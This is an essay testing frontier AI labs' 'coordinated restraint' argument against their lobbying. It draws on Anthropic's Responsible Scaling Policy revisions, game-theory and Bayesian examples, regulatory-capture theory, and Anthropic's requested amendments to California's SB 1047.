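# AI labs' lobbying on regulation as a test of their case for coordinated restraint

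## The coordination defense and why lobbying bears on it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three of the best known, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all warn about what they are building. In May 2023 their chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the companies have kept building. A common explanation is that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, though it would slow down or stop if every serious competitor did too. The coordination defense is the claim that a lab is right to keep building on these grounds. A lab that wants everyone restrained together should want laws that restrain everyone, so outsiders can compare its defense with its lobbying record, which includes letters, endorsements and campaign money.

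### Why a worried lab builds anyway

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of disaster from AI depend on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and so are not fixed. He points to how carefully they train a model, how they test its safeguards, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Since many actors can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a lot that some of them do it well. That is a reason to take part, and the coordination defense, outlined below, adds a reason not to leave.

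1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and how likely that is depends on the care its developers take.
2. Several developers can build it, so the danger to the public comes from all of them together.
3. If one careful developer stops alone, the others carry on. The least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its safety research and its influence.
4. Stopping alone therefore leaves the world no safer, and perhaps less safe.
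5. If every serious competitor had to stop or slow down together, step 3 would no longer apply, and the careful developer should accept the same restraint.

Step 3 is the weak point because it treats rivals' speed as fixed, when a leading lab helps to set it. Anthropic conceded this in its Risk Report of February 2026, the first in a series of public assessments of how dangerous its models are. Other developers can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business pays, so a lab with good safeguards may be speeding up labs without them. Anthropic was unsure whether this acceleration raises or lowers the risk overall. It weighed the acceleration against the benefits of staying at the frontier, which include developing safeguards cheap enough for others to copy and advising policymakers with a credibility it would otherwise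 lack.

There is also a little evidence on how much is lost when one lab pauses alone. OpenAI stopped training runs for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked drily in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that America had not lost to China in the meantime. Two weeks is too short to settle much, since a defender of step 3 has months or years in mind.

Outsiders can check very little of steps 1 to 4, because those steps depend on what would happen if the lab stopped. Step 5 is more useful to outsiders because it commits the lab to wanting something in the actual world.

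### Anthropic's written version

Anthropic gives the fullest statement of the defense in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise that Anthropic would pause if necessary, even if other labs did not.

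A footnote always qualified the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI, reports that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. So even the older policy combined permission to lower safeguards because of competitors with a commitment to lobby for rules on them.

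In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0 and moved the argument from the footnote to the introduction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result that is bad for all of them. The earlier policy had promised to limit the risk from Anthropic's own models whatever others did. Anthropic now argued that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society, and that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the passage almost word for word.

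Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the highest tiers of the old policy asked for protections that no company could build alone. Third, the political climate had turned against regulation, and there had been little progress on safety at the federal level. The third reason fits poorly with the other two, because Anthropic uses slow government action to justify promising less, while a lab's lobbying might change how government acts.

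Anthropic's new policy has one list of what the company plans to do regardless of anyone else, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic declines to commit to the second list unilaterally. The lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior and externally reviewed Risk Reports. The industry-wide list includes a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the company's own chief executive, could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe.

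Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to lower it if others were lax. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it if others do, or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but it dropped the implied promise to pause alone. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to pause under any conditions.

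Appendix A of the policy sets out how Anthropic will act depending on where its competitors stand. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and again delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying anything.

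The appendix does not require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the coordination defense was made for. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in that situation.

The company has since shown some restraint without waiting for others. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). Anthropic gives something up by doing this, and the pause counts against reading step 3 as ruling out all unilateral caution. But a lab can keep training models while holding back their release, and the defense is mainly about who leads in development.

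### Where the policy brings in lobbying

Anthropic itself makes the link to politics in its RSP, which names policy advocacy as one way the company will advance the industry-wide list, along with setting an example, solving technical problems and working through industry groups. Anthropic also writes that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the arguments are adequate.

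A second passage concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high in absolute terms, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the report must describe what it did to raise public awareness and "to encourage appropriate regulatory action". Anthropic only has to describe its efforts, so a short list would be enough, and the policy sets no standard for how strong the regulation has to be.

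By Anthropic's own ratings, neither the February nor the August 2026 report triggered the duty. In February it rated the risk low for each of its main threats. In August it raised its estimate for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but only from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Both reports discuss advocacy anyway. The February report says that Anthropic analyzed the pros and cons of SB 1047, a California safety bill, and supported a later one, SB 53. According to thezvi's summary, the August report adds support for an Illinois law and a Massachusetts proposal, and opposition to federal override of state laws. Both reports list these efforts among the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. This is easier than what the policy requires when risk is high, which is to present the advocacy alongside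 an admission that the industry is dangerous and that Anthropic is going ahead regardless.

Anthropic decides for itself whether risk is high, so it also controls when the duty begins. The question may come up soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10, 2026 amendment to the company's stock-market prospectus, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that its threshold for AI-accelerated research was met, based on what it expects from future models. Meeting a capability threshold is not the same as finding the risk high, but the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will have to address both.

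The coordination defense centers on the speed of AI development, which Anthropic's policy work began to address only recently. In October 2026, the company added a goal to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals. By January 15, 2027, it aims to publish either options for governments to target the pace of AI development directly or an explanation of why it chose not to. Anthropic acknowledged that its existing proposals concentrate on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems.

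### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's version is older and looser. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI expressed concern about a late race to advanced AI with no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building it first. The Charter does not mention a general halt. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to the coordination defense in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, suggesting that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its counterpart to the RSP, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change and acknowledges it publicly. This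 provision is more like Anthropic's old footnote than its new policy.

Google DeepMind reached Anthropic's present position a year earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and warned that DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others did. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, went further at Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would back a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. An answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than a written policy, such as the RSP or Anthropic's June 2026 statement on a verified pause. Neither OpenAI's framework nor DeepMind's requires the company to account for its lobbying, so for these two labs the link between lobbying and the coordination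 defense has to come from the argument itself.

### The lobbying test

Anthropic observes that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. A lab that would accept restraint if it applied to all labs therefore has a reason to support binding rules, meaning legal duties with penalties, for all frontier developers. The lobbying test is whether the lab's lobbying supports such rules. Williams and Freund put a version of this test to Anthropic in their review of the 2026 rewrite. They argued that if collective action is the core problem, the company should by its own logic push for stronger regulation, and its efforts seemed to them to fall short of that. They acknowledged that the political environment made this hard. It is unclear how much any one position proves about a lab's sincerity, since companies oppose bills for good reasons as well as bad ones.

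Applying the test requires knowing what a bill would do and who can pass it. In the United States, both Congress and the states make law. A bill normally has to pass two chambers and then go to the president or, in a state, the governor, who can sign or veto it. State bills usually go by chamber and number, so SB 53 is Senate Bill 53. A state can regulate companies that do business there even if they are based elsewhere, so a large market like California has influence over the whole industry.

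Congress can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. It may set a minimum that states are free to exceed, or forbid them to add anything. Support for preemption is hard to interpret without the rest of the bill, because a lab might want one strong national rule in place of fifty different ones, or it might want the state rules removed and not replaced. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate. The federal government, however, has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

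The rules differ in when they take effect and what they can stop. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon and whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

A disclosure rule such as SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety plan and report incidents, but it does not set how safe the model must be. According to Anthropic's summary when it endorsed the bill, developers must publish reports on catastrophic risk before deploying powerful new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they face fines if they break the commitments in their own plans. A developer that candidly published a weak plan and followed it could still release the model.

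A liability rule makes the developer pay after someone has used the weapon. That prospect may make the developer more careful beforehand, although a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. Pre-harm enforcement would let a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, sue or seek penalties over the weak safeguards before anyone is hurt. Blocking power goes furthest, because a regulator or a court could order the developer to stop training the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it.

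Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations go beyond a disclosure rule by including overseers who would judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. The RSP leaves open what happens to a developer whose argument fails. Unless someone can then penalize or stop that developer, the careless rival in step 3 carries on as before.

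## What a lobbying position can and cannot prove

Hockey players in the late 1960s faced a small version of the labs' problem. Many skated without helmets, partly because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) quotes a player who called this foolish but did it because the others did, and who thought "nobody would mind" if the league required helmets. In secret ballots, players almost always favored a helmet rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A player could therefore skate without a helmet and vote for the rule without contradicting himself, but one who voted against it would have had trouble claiming that he went without a helmet only because everyone else did.

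### The payoff table

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes the problem as it applies to AI companies. Two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners for speed, and each company's payoff depends on both choices. The paper uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are illustrative and count everything a lab cares about, including safety and profit. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

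| | Lab B restrains itself | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 3p to Lab A, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Racing is worth one point more whatever p is, so Lab A races. Lab B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when mutual restraint would have given each 3.

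If a rule is enforced on both labs, only the top-left cell remains. Lab A gets 3 with the rule and 1 without it, so it should want the rule. It could get 4 by racing alone, but without a rule Lab B would race too. Askell and colleagues call the gain from moving to joint restraint the "cooperation surplus", here 2 points for each lab, and argue that companies should be willing to invest in whatever helps them capture it. Lobbying for a law is one such investment.

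Lab A would prefer to have no rule, so that it could race alone, if it thought Lab B was likely enough to hold back voluntarily. If p is the probability that Lab B holds back, having no rule is worth 3p + 1 to Lab A, which exceeds the 3 it would get under a rule once p is above two thirds. But a lab that makes the coordination defense has already told the public that its rivals will not hold back.

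In terms of the table, a lab is "sincere" if it values joint restraint above a race, as the coordination defense claims it does. A lab that expects to win the race might privately value the bottom-right cell at 3.5 instead of 1. That lab would gain nothing from the rule, but it might still find it convenient to talk as if it would.

### Four conditions for a real bill

No actual bill is as simple as the rule in the table. A lab that uses the coordination defense is committed to supporting a bill only if the bill meets four conditions: coverage, enforceability, relevant content and acceptable cost. If a bill fails one of them, even a sincere lab has a legitimate reason to oppose it, and outsiders can check whether the bill does fail.

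Coverage means that the rule binds every competitor that matters. In Schelling's whaling example, ships that respect a quota gain nothing by it, however many they are, if enough others hunt without limit. Amodei made a similar point about AI in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), saying that for some dangers it does not help if three companies out of five are safe and the other two are not. An outsider can check coverage by listing the companies that train frontier models and seeing which of them a bill would reach. A state law, for example, has little power over a Chinese developer that does no business in the state.

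Enforceability depends on whether someone can detect a violation and punish it severely enough to deter it. In the table, racing beats restraint by one point, so the expected penalty has to be larger than one. If the regulator sets a fine of 2 but succeeds in imposing it only one time in four, the expected penalty is 0.5, and both labs would still race. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation programs in the nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear program, which inspects plants, has generally done better, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator backs it with the power to monitor and punish.

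A rule is relevant if it restrains the activity that causes the danger. If the danger comes from how fast labs build, a duty to publish safety plans isn't relevant, because labs can publish them and keep racing. A rule on releases might be enough if the danger comes from releasing models with weak safeguards. A lab that objects to a rule as irrelevant therefore has to say which danger it means.

A rule's cost is acceptable if it is less than the surplus the rule protects. In the table, a lab could lose up to 2 points through compliance costs and lost benefits and still come out ahead. Askell and colleagues warn that poorly designed regulation can also discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public.

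A lab that supports coordinated restraint but objects to a particular bill should propose a way to fix it. If the bill's coverage is too narrow, the lab should ask Congress or other governments for a wider rule. If the penalties are too weak, it should propose stronger ones. If compliance costs too much, it should offer a cheaper way to get the same restraint. Proposed amendments are therefore better evidence than support or opposition alone, because they show which defect the lab wanted to fix and whether the amended bill would still impose any restraint.

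### How far a position should move an outsider

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a lobbying position. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the lab is sincere before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the lab is sincere, divided by its probability if the lab is not. The example below starts from even odds and uses illustrative probabilities, since nobody has measured the real ones.

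| What the lab does | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the lab is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a mild disclosure rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Supports a rule with blocking power | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Opposes a strong, well-designed rule | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 27% |

For the mild rule, even odds times 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which raises the estimate only from 50% to 60%. An insincere lab would probably support the rule too, because it is a small burden and supporting it looks good. Blocking power could make a lab lose a whole product, so support for it is much harder to attribute to insincere motives. Opposition to a strong rule is evidence against a lab's sincerity, but not proof. The 0.3 allows for sincere labs that misjudge a good bill or think the timing is wrong.

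Several endorsements of similar mild laws are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly repeat one decision. Once a company has endorsed a disclosure law in one state, for whatever reason, it will almost certainly endorse a near copy in another. If the chance of the second endorsement, given the first, is 0.98 for a sincere lab and 0.95 for an insincere one, the estimate that the lab is sincere rises only from 60% to about 61%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of five laws would wrongly treat the endorsements as independent and give 88%, more than for a single endorsement of a rule with blocking power. Outsiders learn more from a later endorsement if the law is stricter or if supporting it has become politically damaging.

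CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, recommends that governments and companies judge each other's intentions in AI by costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it went back on them. Reversing a public endorsement may embarrass a company somewhat, but a law constrains it much more because it stays binding even if the company changes its mind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a developer can signal good intent without acting on it. Endorsing a strong bill that has no chance of passing is a very fakeable signal. The 86% in the table is based on a bill that might pass.

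### Why a company might support a rule

The payoff table for a safety race also fits a price war. Sellers would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is mostly good for consumers, and antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to end one. So a lab that asks for binding rules on everyone may want safety, or it may want to limit competition for profit, as a cartel does.

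The economist George Stigler made the classic case for suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Only the state can lawfully compel people, and Stigler expects every industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new rivals. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board was created in 1938. Economists call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

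Critics have often accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The chipmaker Nvidia had already criticized Amodei's calls for regulation as an attempt to use regulatory capture against open source, according to Fortune (2025).

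*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, including rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AI fits all of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, and a high risk of capture would support its case. Yet it concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, though it adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

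*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. A mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing a dominant firm almost nothing. Suppose every AI developer must buy a $10 million safety audit. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. As the small companies shrink or leave the market, the large one can charge more. The large company profits from the rule if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its average cost.

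Outsiders can partly check for capture by looking at which companies a rule burdens. A rule that exempts small developers and falls hardest on the leaders is a poor tool for raising rivals' costs, although a threshold set just below the leaders could still hurt the companies chasing them. Amodei used this defense in August 2026. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he replied to talk of capture that Anthropic has favored policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. If it has, that is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But Stigler found that small firms tend to get more from politics than their market share would give them, so an exemption in a finished law may be the legislature's doing. It counts in a lab's favor only if the lab asked for it or at least did not resist it.

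Mixed motives are common. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, describes laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists back them on moral grounds, and bootleggers back them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. Yandle, who had reviewed federal regulations for the US government, was surprised to find industry representatives who feared losing costly rules. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in 2023. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, quotes his claim that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", though his firm declined to name any of them. Andreessen had his own interests as an investor in technology startups and a Meta board member.

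A lab could be both Baptist and bootlegger, with staff who fear catastrophe and a finance department that likes the barrier to entry. The bootlegger's profit also doesn't make the law a bad one. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, describes Sam Peltzman's softer reading of Stigler, in which a rule can improve safety overall and still favor large firms. Peltzman's example is drug approval, whose costs established companies bear far more easily than small innovators. Proof that a lab would profit from a rule therefore makes its support for the rule weaker evidence of sincerity, but does not show that the lab is insincere.

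A company may also support a rule for its reputation with customers, recruits and politicians. The sign of this would be public support with no private lobbying behind it. Private lobbying is the closest a lab comes to casting a secret ballot, and the hockey players' ballots were informative because they were secret. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that, across US companies, taking a public stance on a societal issue has a correlation of only about 0.12 with spending on lobbying and 0.11 with political donations, so the companies that speak up are often not the ones that lobby. This result may not carry over to labs, because a lab's stance on its own regulation is closer to its business than most of the stances in the study, but it suggests that a press release is a poor guide to what a company's lobbyists are doing.

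### Why a company might oppose one

The obvious explanation is commercial interest. A company with this motive would object most to the parts of a bill that could make it lose a product or reveal something valuable, and would keep objecting after the legislature fixed the flaws it had complained about. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that labs have no clear business interest in disclosing certain information about how they train models, although better governance probably requires it. A lab's position on that kind of duty is stronger evidence than its position on duties it already meets voluntarily.

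A lab may also believe that a bill is bad. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Amodei warns that lawmakers dealing with a fast-moving technology can easily regulate the wrong things. A lab with this objection should be able to point to the lines it thinks are wrong and offer replacements that restrain developers at least as much. It should also drop its opposition if lawmakers adopt them. A commercially motivated lab can propose the same changes, so a lab's response to the amended bill is better evidence of its motives than its proposal.

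Amodei also makes a political argument. In the Lex Fridman interview, he asked advocates of regulation to imagine a rule that makes companies hire lawyers and run tests for things that are clearly not dangerous. He predicted that after six months people would conclude that the safety risks were nonsense, and the result would be "a durable consensus against regulation". On this view, a sincere lab might oppose a clumsy safety bill because it wants strong rules later. The argument is plausible but also very convenient for labs, which can use it to put off any rule. Amodei limited it by saying that something needed to happen in 2025 and that he would be worried if the year ended with nothing done. He also said that companies could not be trusted to keep to voluntary plans on their own. A lab that opposes bills for this reason should soon back a better-targeted one, and should ask for more as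 early rules prove workable. If it keeps asking for the same mild rule while its models grow more dangerous, commercial interest becomes the better explanation.

### Whether lobbying should be the main standard

Some people who worry about AI risk would judge labs mainly by their lobbying. They accept that a sacrifice by one company achieves little, but argue that a company that helps pass a good law also changes what its rivals do. They conclude that activists should focus their pressure on what labs ask of governments. This standard is attractive because it accepts the labs' own account of the problem. But even if a lab sincerely wants common restraint, its lobbying record cannot show whether it is right that stopping alone would be futile.

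Other critics think that dependence on investors determines how every frontier lab will lobby. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and those who supply them can switch to another lab. In these critics' view, suppliers will not back a company that might shelve a product for reasons beyond its legal liability. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore act like any profit-maximizing company and fight or soften outside constraints. The critics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days he was back in charge. They conclude that the public should treat the labs' policy teams as ordinary corporate lobbyists, however well-meaning the people in them are.

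If investors will not let labs support strong rules, sincere and insincere labs would both oppose them, so a lab's lobbying would be weak evidence of its sincerity. The coordination defense would still fail, because a lab that cannot support common restraint cannot keep its side of the bargain, whatever its leaders privately want.

The investor argument is probably too strong. A rule that binds every lab gives investors no reason to move their money to a rival, although it may still lower profits across the industry. Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models in November 2026 shows that a lab can sometimes hold back a product without immediately losing its backers. Askell and colleagues assume pure profit-seeking in much of their analysis as a worst case, but they do not consider it a plausible description of real companies, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.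 If even one lab lobbied hard for a rule that would cost it a lot of money, that would be strong evidence against the investor argument.

Defenders of the labs reply that influence requires compromise. A company that demands a licensing regime from a hostile Congress may get nothing and lose its influence over a smaller bill that could have passed. This is a fair point, and the calculation can include it. In the example, where 60% of sincere labs would support a rule with blocking power, a lab's failure to support one would lower the estimate of its sincerity from 50% to 31%. If only 30% would support it, because sincere labs often hold back to preserve their influence, the estimate would fall only to 44%.

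The need to compromise can explain why a lab stays silent about a weak bill, or settles for it, when nothing stronger could pass, but not why a lab works to weaken a bill that already had the votes. The useful comparison is between the bill the lab asked for and the one legislators would have passed without its lobbying, and whether the lab made the result stronger or weaker.

### Whether any record could count against the defense

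Every bill has some flaw in coverage, enforcement, content or cost. A lab that demanded a flawless bill could therefore oppose every bill and still claim to want restraint. No evidence could then count against the coordination defense.

The payoff table does not support such a demand. Suppose a law certainly binds Lab A but restrains Lab B only with probability r, and that complying lowers Lab A's payoff by 0.5. Before that reduction, Lab A gets 3 if the law restrains Lab B and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 3r − 0.5 with the law, compared with 1 without it. Lab A should therefore favor the law if r is above one half. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but the lab should always compare the law with the race it says it is trapped in. The worse it thinks that race is, the more flaws it should accept in a rule that would end the race.

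A lab cannot consistently ask for credit when it endorses a strong bill and also maintain that opposing one is no evidence of insincerity. If sincere and insincere labs were equally likely to oppose strong rules, and equally likely to stay silent, they would also be equally likely to support them. Support would then prove no more than opposition.

A lab can avoid the problem by describing in advance a rule it would accept, including which companies it must cover and what penalties it must carry, and then backing a bill that comes close. Without such a description, outsiders can still check whether the lab's objections change from one bill to the next. Suppose a lab opposes a state bill because only Congress can cover the whole country, and then opposes a federal bill because only a treaty can cover China. Either objection could be honest. But if the lab never works for the treaty either,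 it has used coverage as a reason to avoid rules, and there is little reason to believe its claim to want them.

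## Letters on California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have put binding safety duties on frontier developers. California's legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic and OpenAI stated their positions in formal letters while legislators were still working on the text, so outsiders can compare what each lab asked for with what the bill required.

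### The bill in July 2024

The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but not the $100 million minimum. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the covered models as so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

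Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan to manage catastrophic risk. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or crime by a model; or other harm of similar gravity. If an unreasonable risk remained after training, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

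The bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and review yearly certificates of compliance. A senior officer of each developer would have had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2028, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 the Attorney General could have sought a fine for any violation, even if no one had been harmed. The fine could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could also have ordered a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

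The July bill allowed enforcement before harm occurred and included some blocking power. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime and that its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The bill also did not limit how fast a developer with reasonable safeguards could train models. It was still relevant to the coordination defense, because the careless rival in that argument would have had to meet the same standard of care as everyone else.

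### Anthropic's letter of July 23

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if it were amended. The company admitted that it did not believe the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It concluded that regulation had to supply them, but objected to how the bill did so.

Anthropic's largest request was that every covered developer write and publish an SSP but that the state have no say over its contents, so that companies could experiment until good practice emerged. Anthropic's own RSP was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency that had never built a frontier model might require the wrong things. This was a fair worry in 2024, but the July bill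 gave the agency less control than Anthropic implied with the word "prescriptive". Developers had to consider the agency's guidance but were free to depart from it, and under the bill's text, reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

If the state set no standards, it would need fewer powers to act before a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted to allow enforcement before harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety and security protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

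In exchange, Anthropic proposed that if a defect in a developer's SSP contributed to a catastrophe, a court should weigh the quality of the SSP in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could then be held partly liable even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers, it said, can in principle train a system to refuse, so they owe the public a duty to try.

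Anthropic asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, which it considered no longer necessary. Under its proposal, an existing agency could still raise the computing threshold, so that the law covered fewer models, but could not lower it. Whistleblower protections would cover only a developer's direct employees, and only reports about false statements or breaches of the developer's safety and security protocol. Anthropic feared that broader wording would encourage spurious reports that leaked intellectual property. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, because in its experience a short deadline distracts the people handling the problem. It also wanted courts to order "full securing" of a dangerous model instead of deletion, which would let the developer keep a few heavily guarded copies.

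In the earlier example, a poorly safeguarded model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have sought a fine at once. Under Anthropic's version, if the developer had published a weak plan and followed it, the state could have acted before an attack only if the danger was imminent. A judge might have decided that the eve of a release was imminent enough, or might have wanted evidence of an actual plot. If the danger did not qualify, the state would have had to wait for the attack and rely on liability.

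Anthropic committed to supporting the bill only if legislators made all the changes it requested. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some of them.

### What legislators changed

Wiener announced his amendments on August 15. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that the legislature had taken advice from Anthropic, and quoted Wiener calling the changes he had accepted "very reasonable". Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

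| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| No state-set standards for SSPs | Partly met: "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", and developers still had to consider state guidance |
| Pre-harm enforcement only for missing or false plans and imminent catastrophe | Partly met: fines only after harm or for imminent risk, but injunctions for any violation |
| Quality of the SSP counts when a court judges the developer's care | Met |
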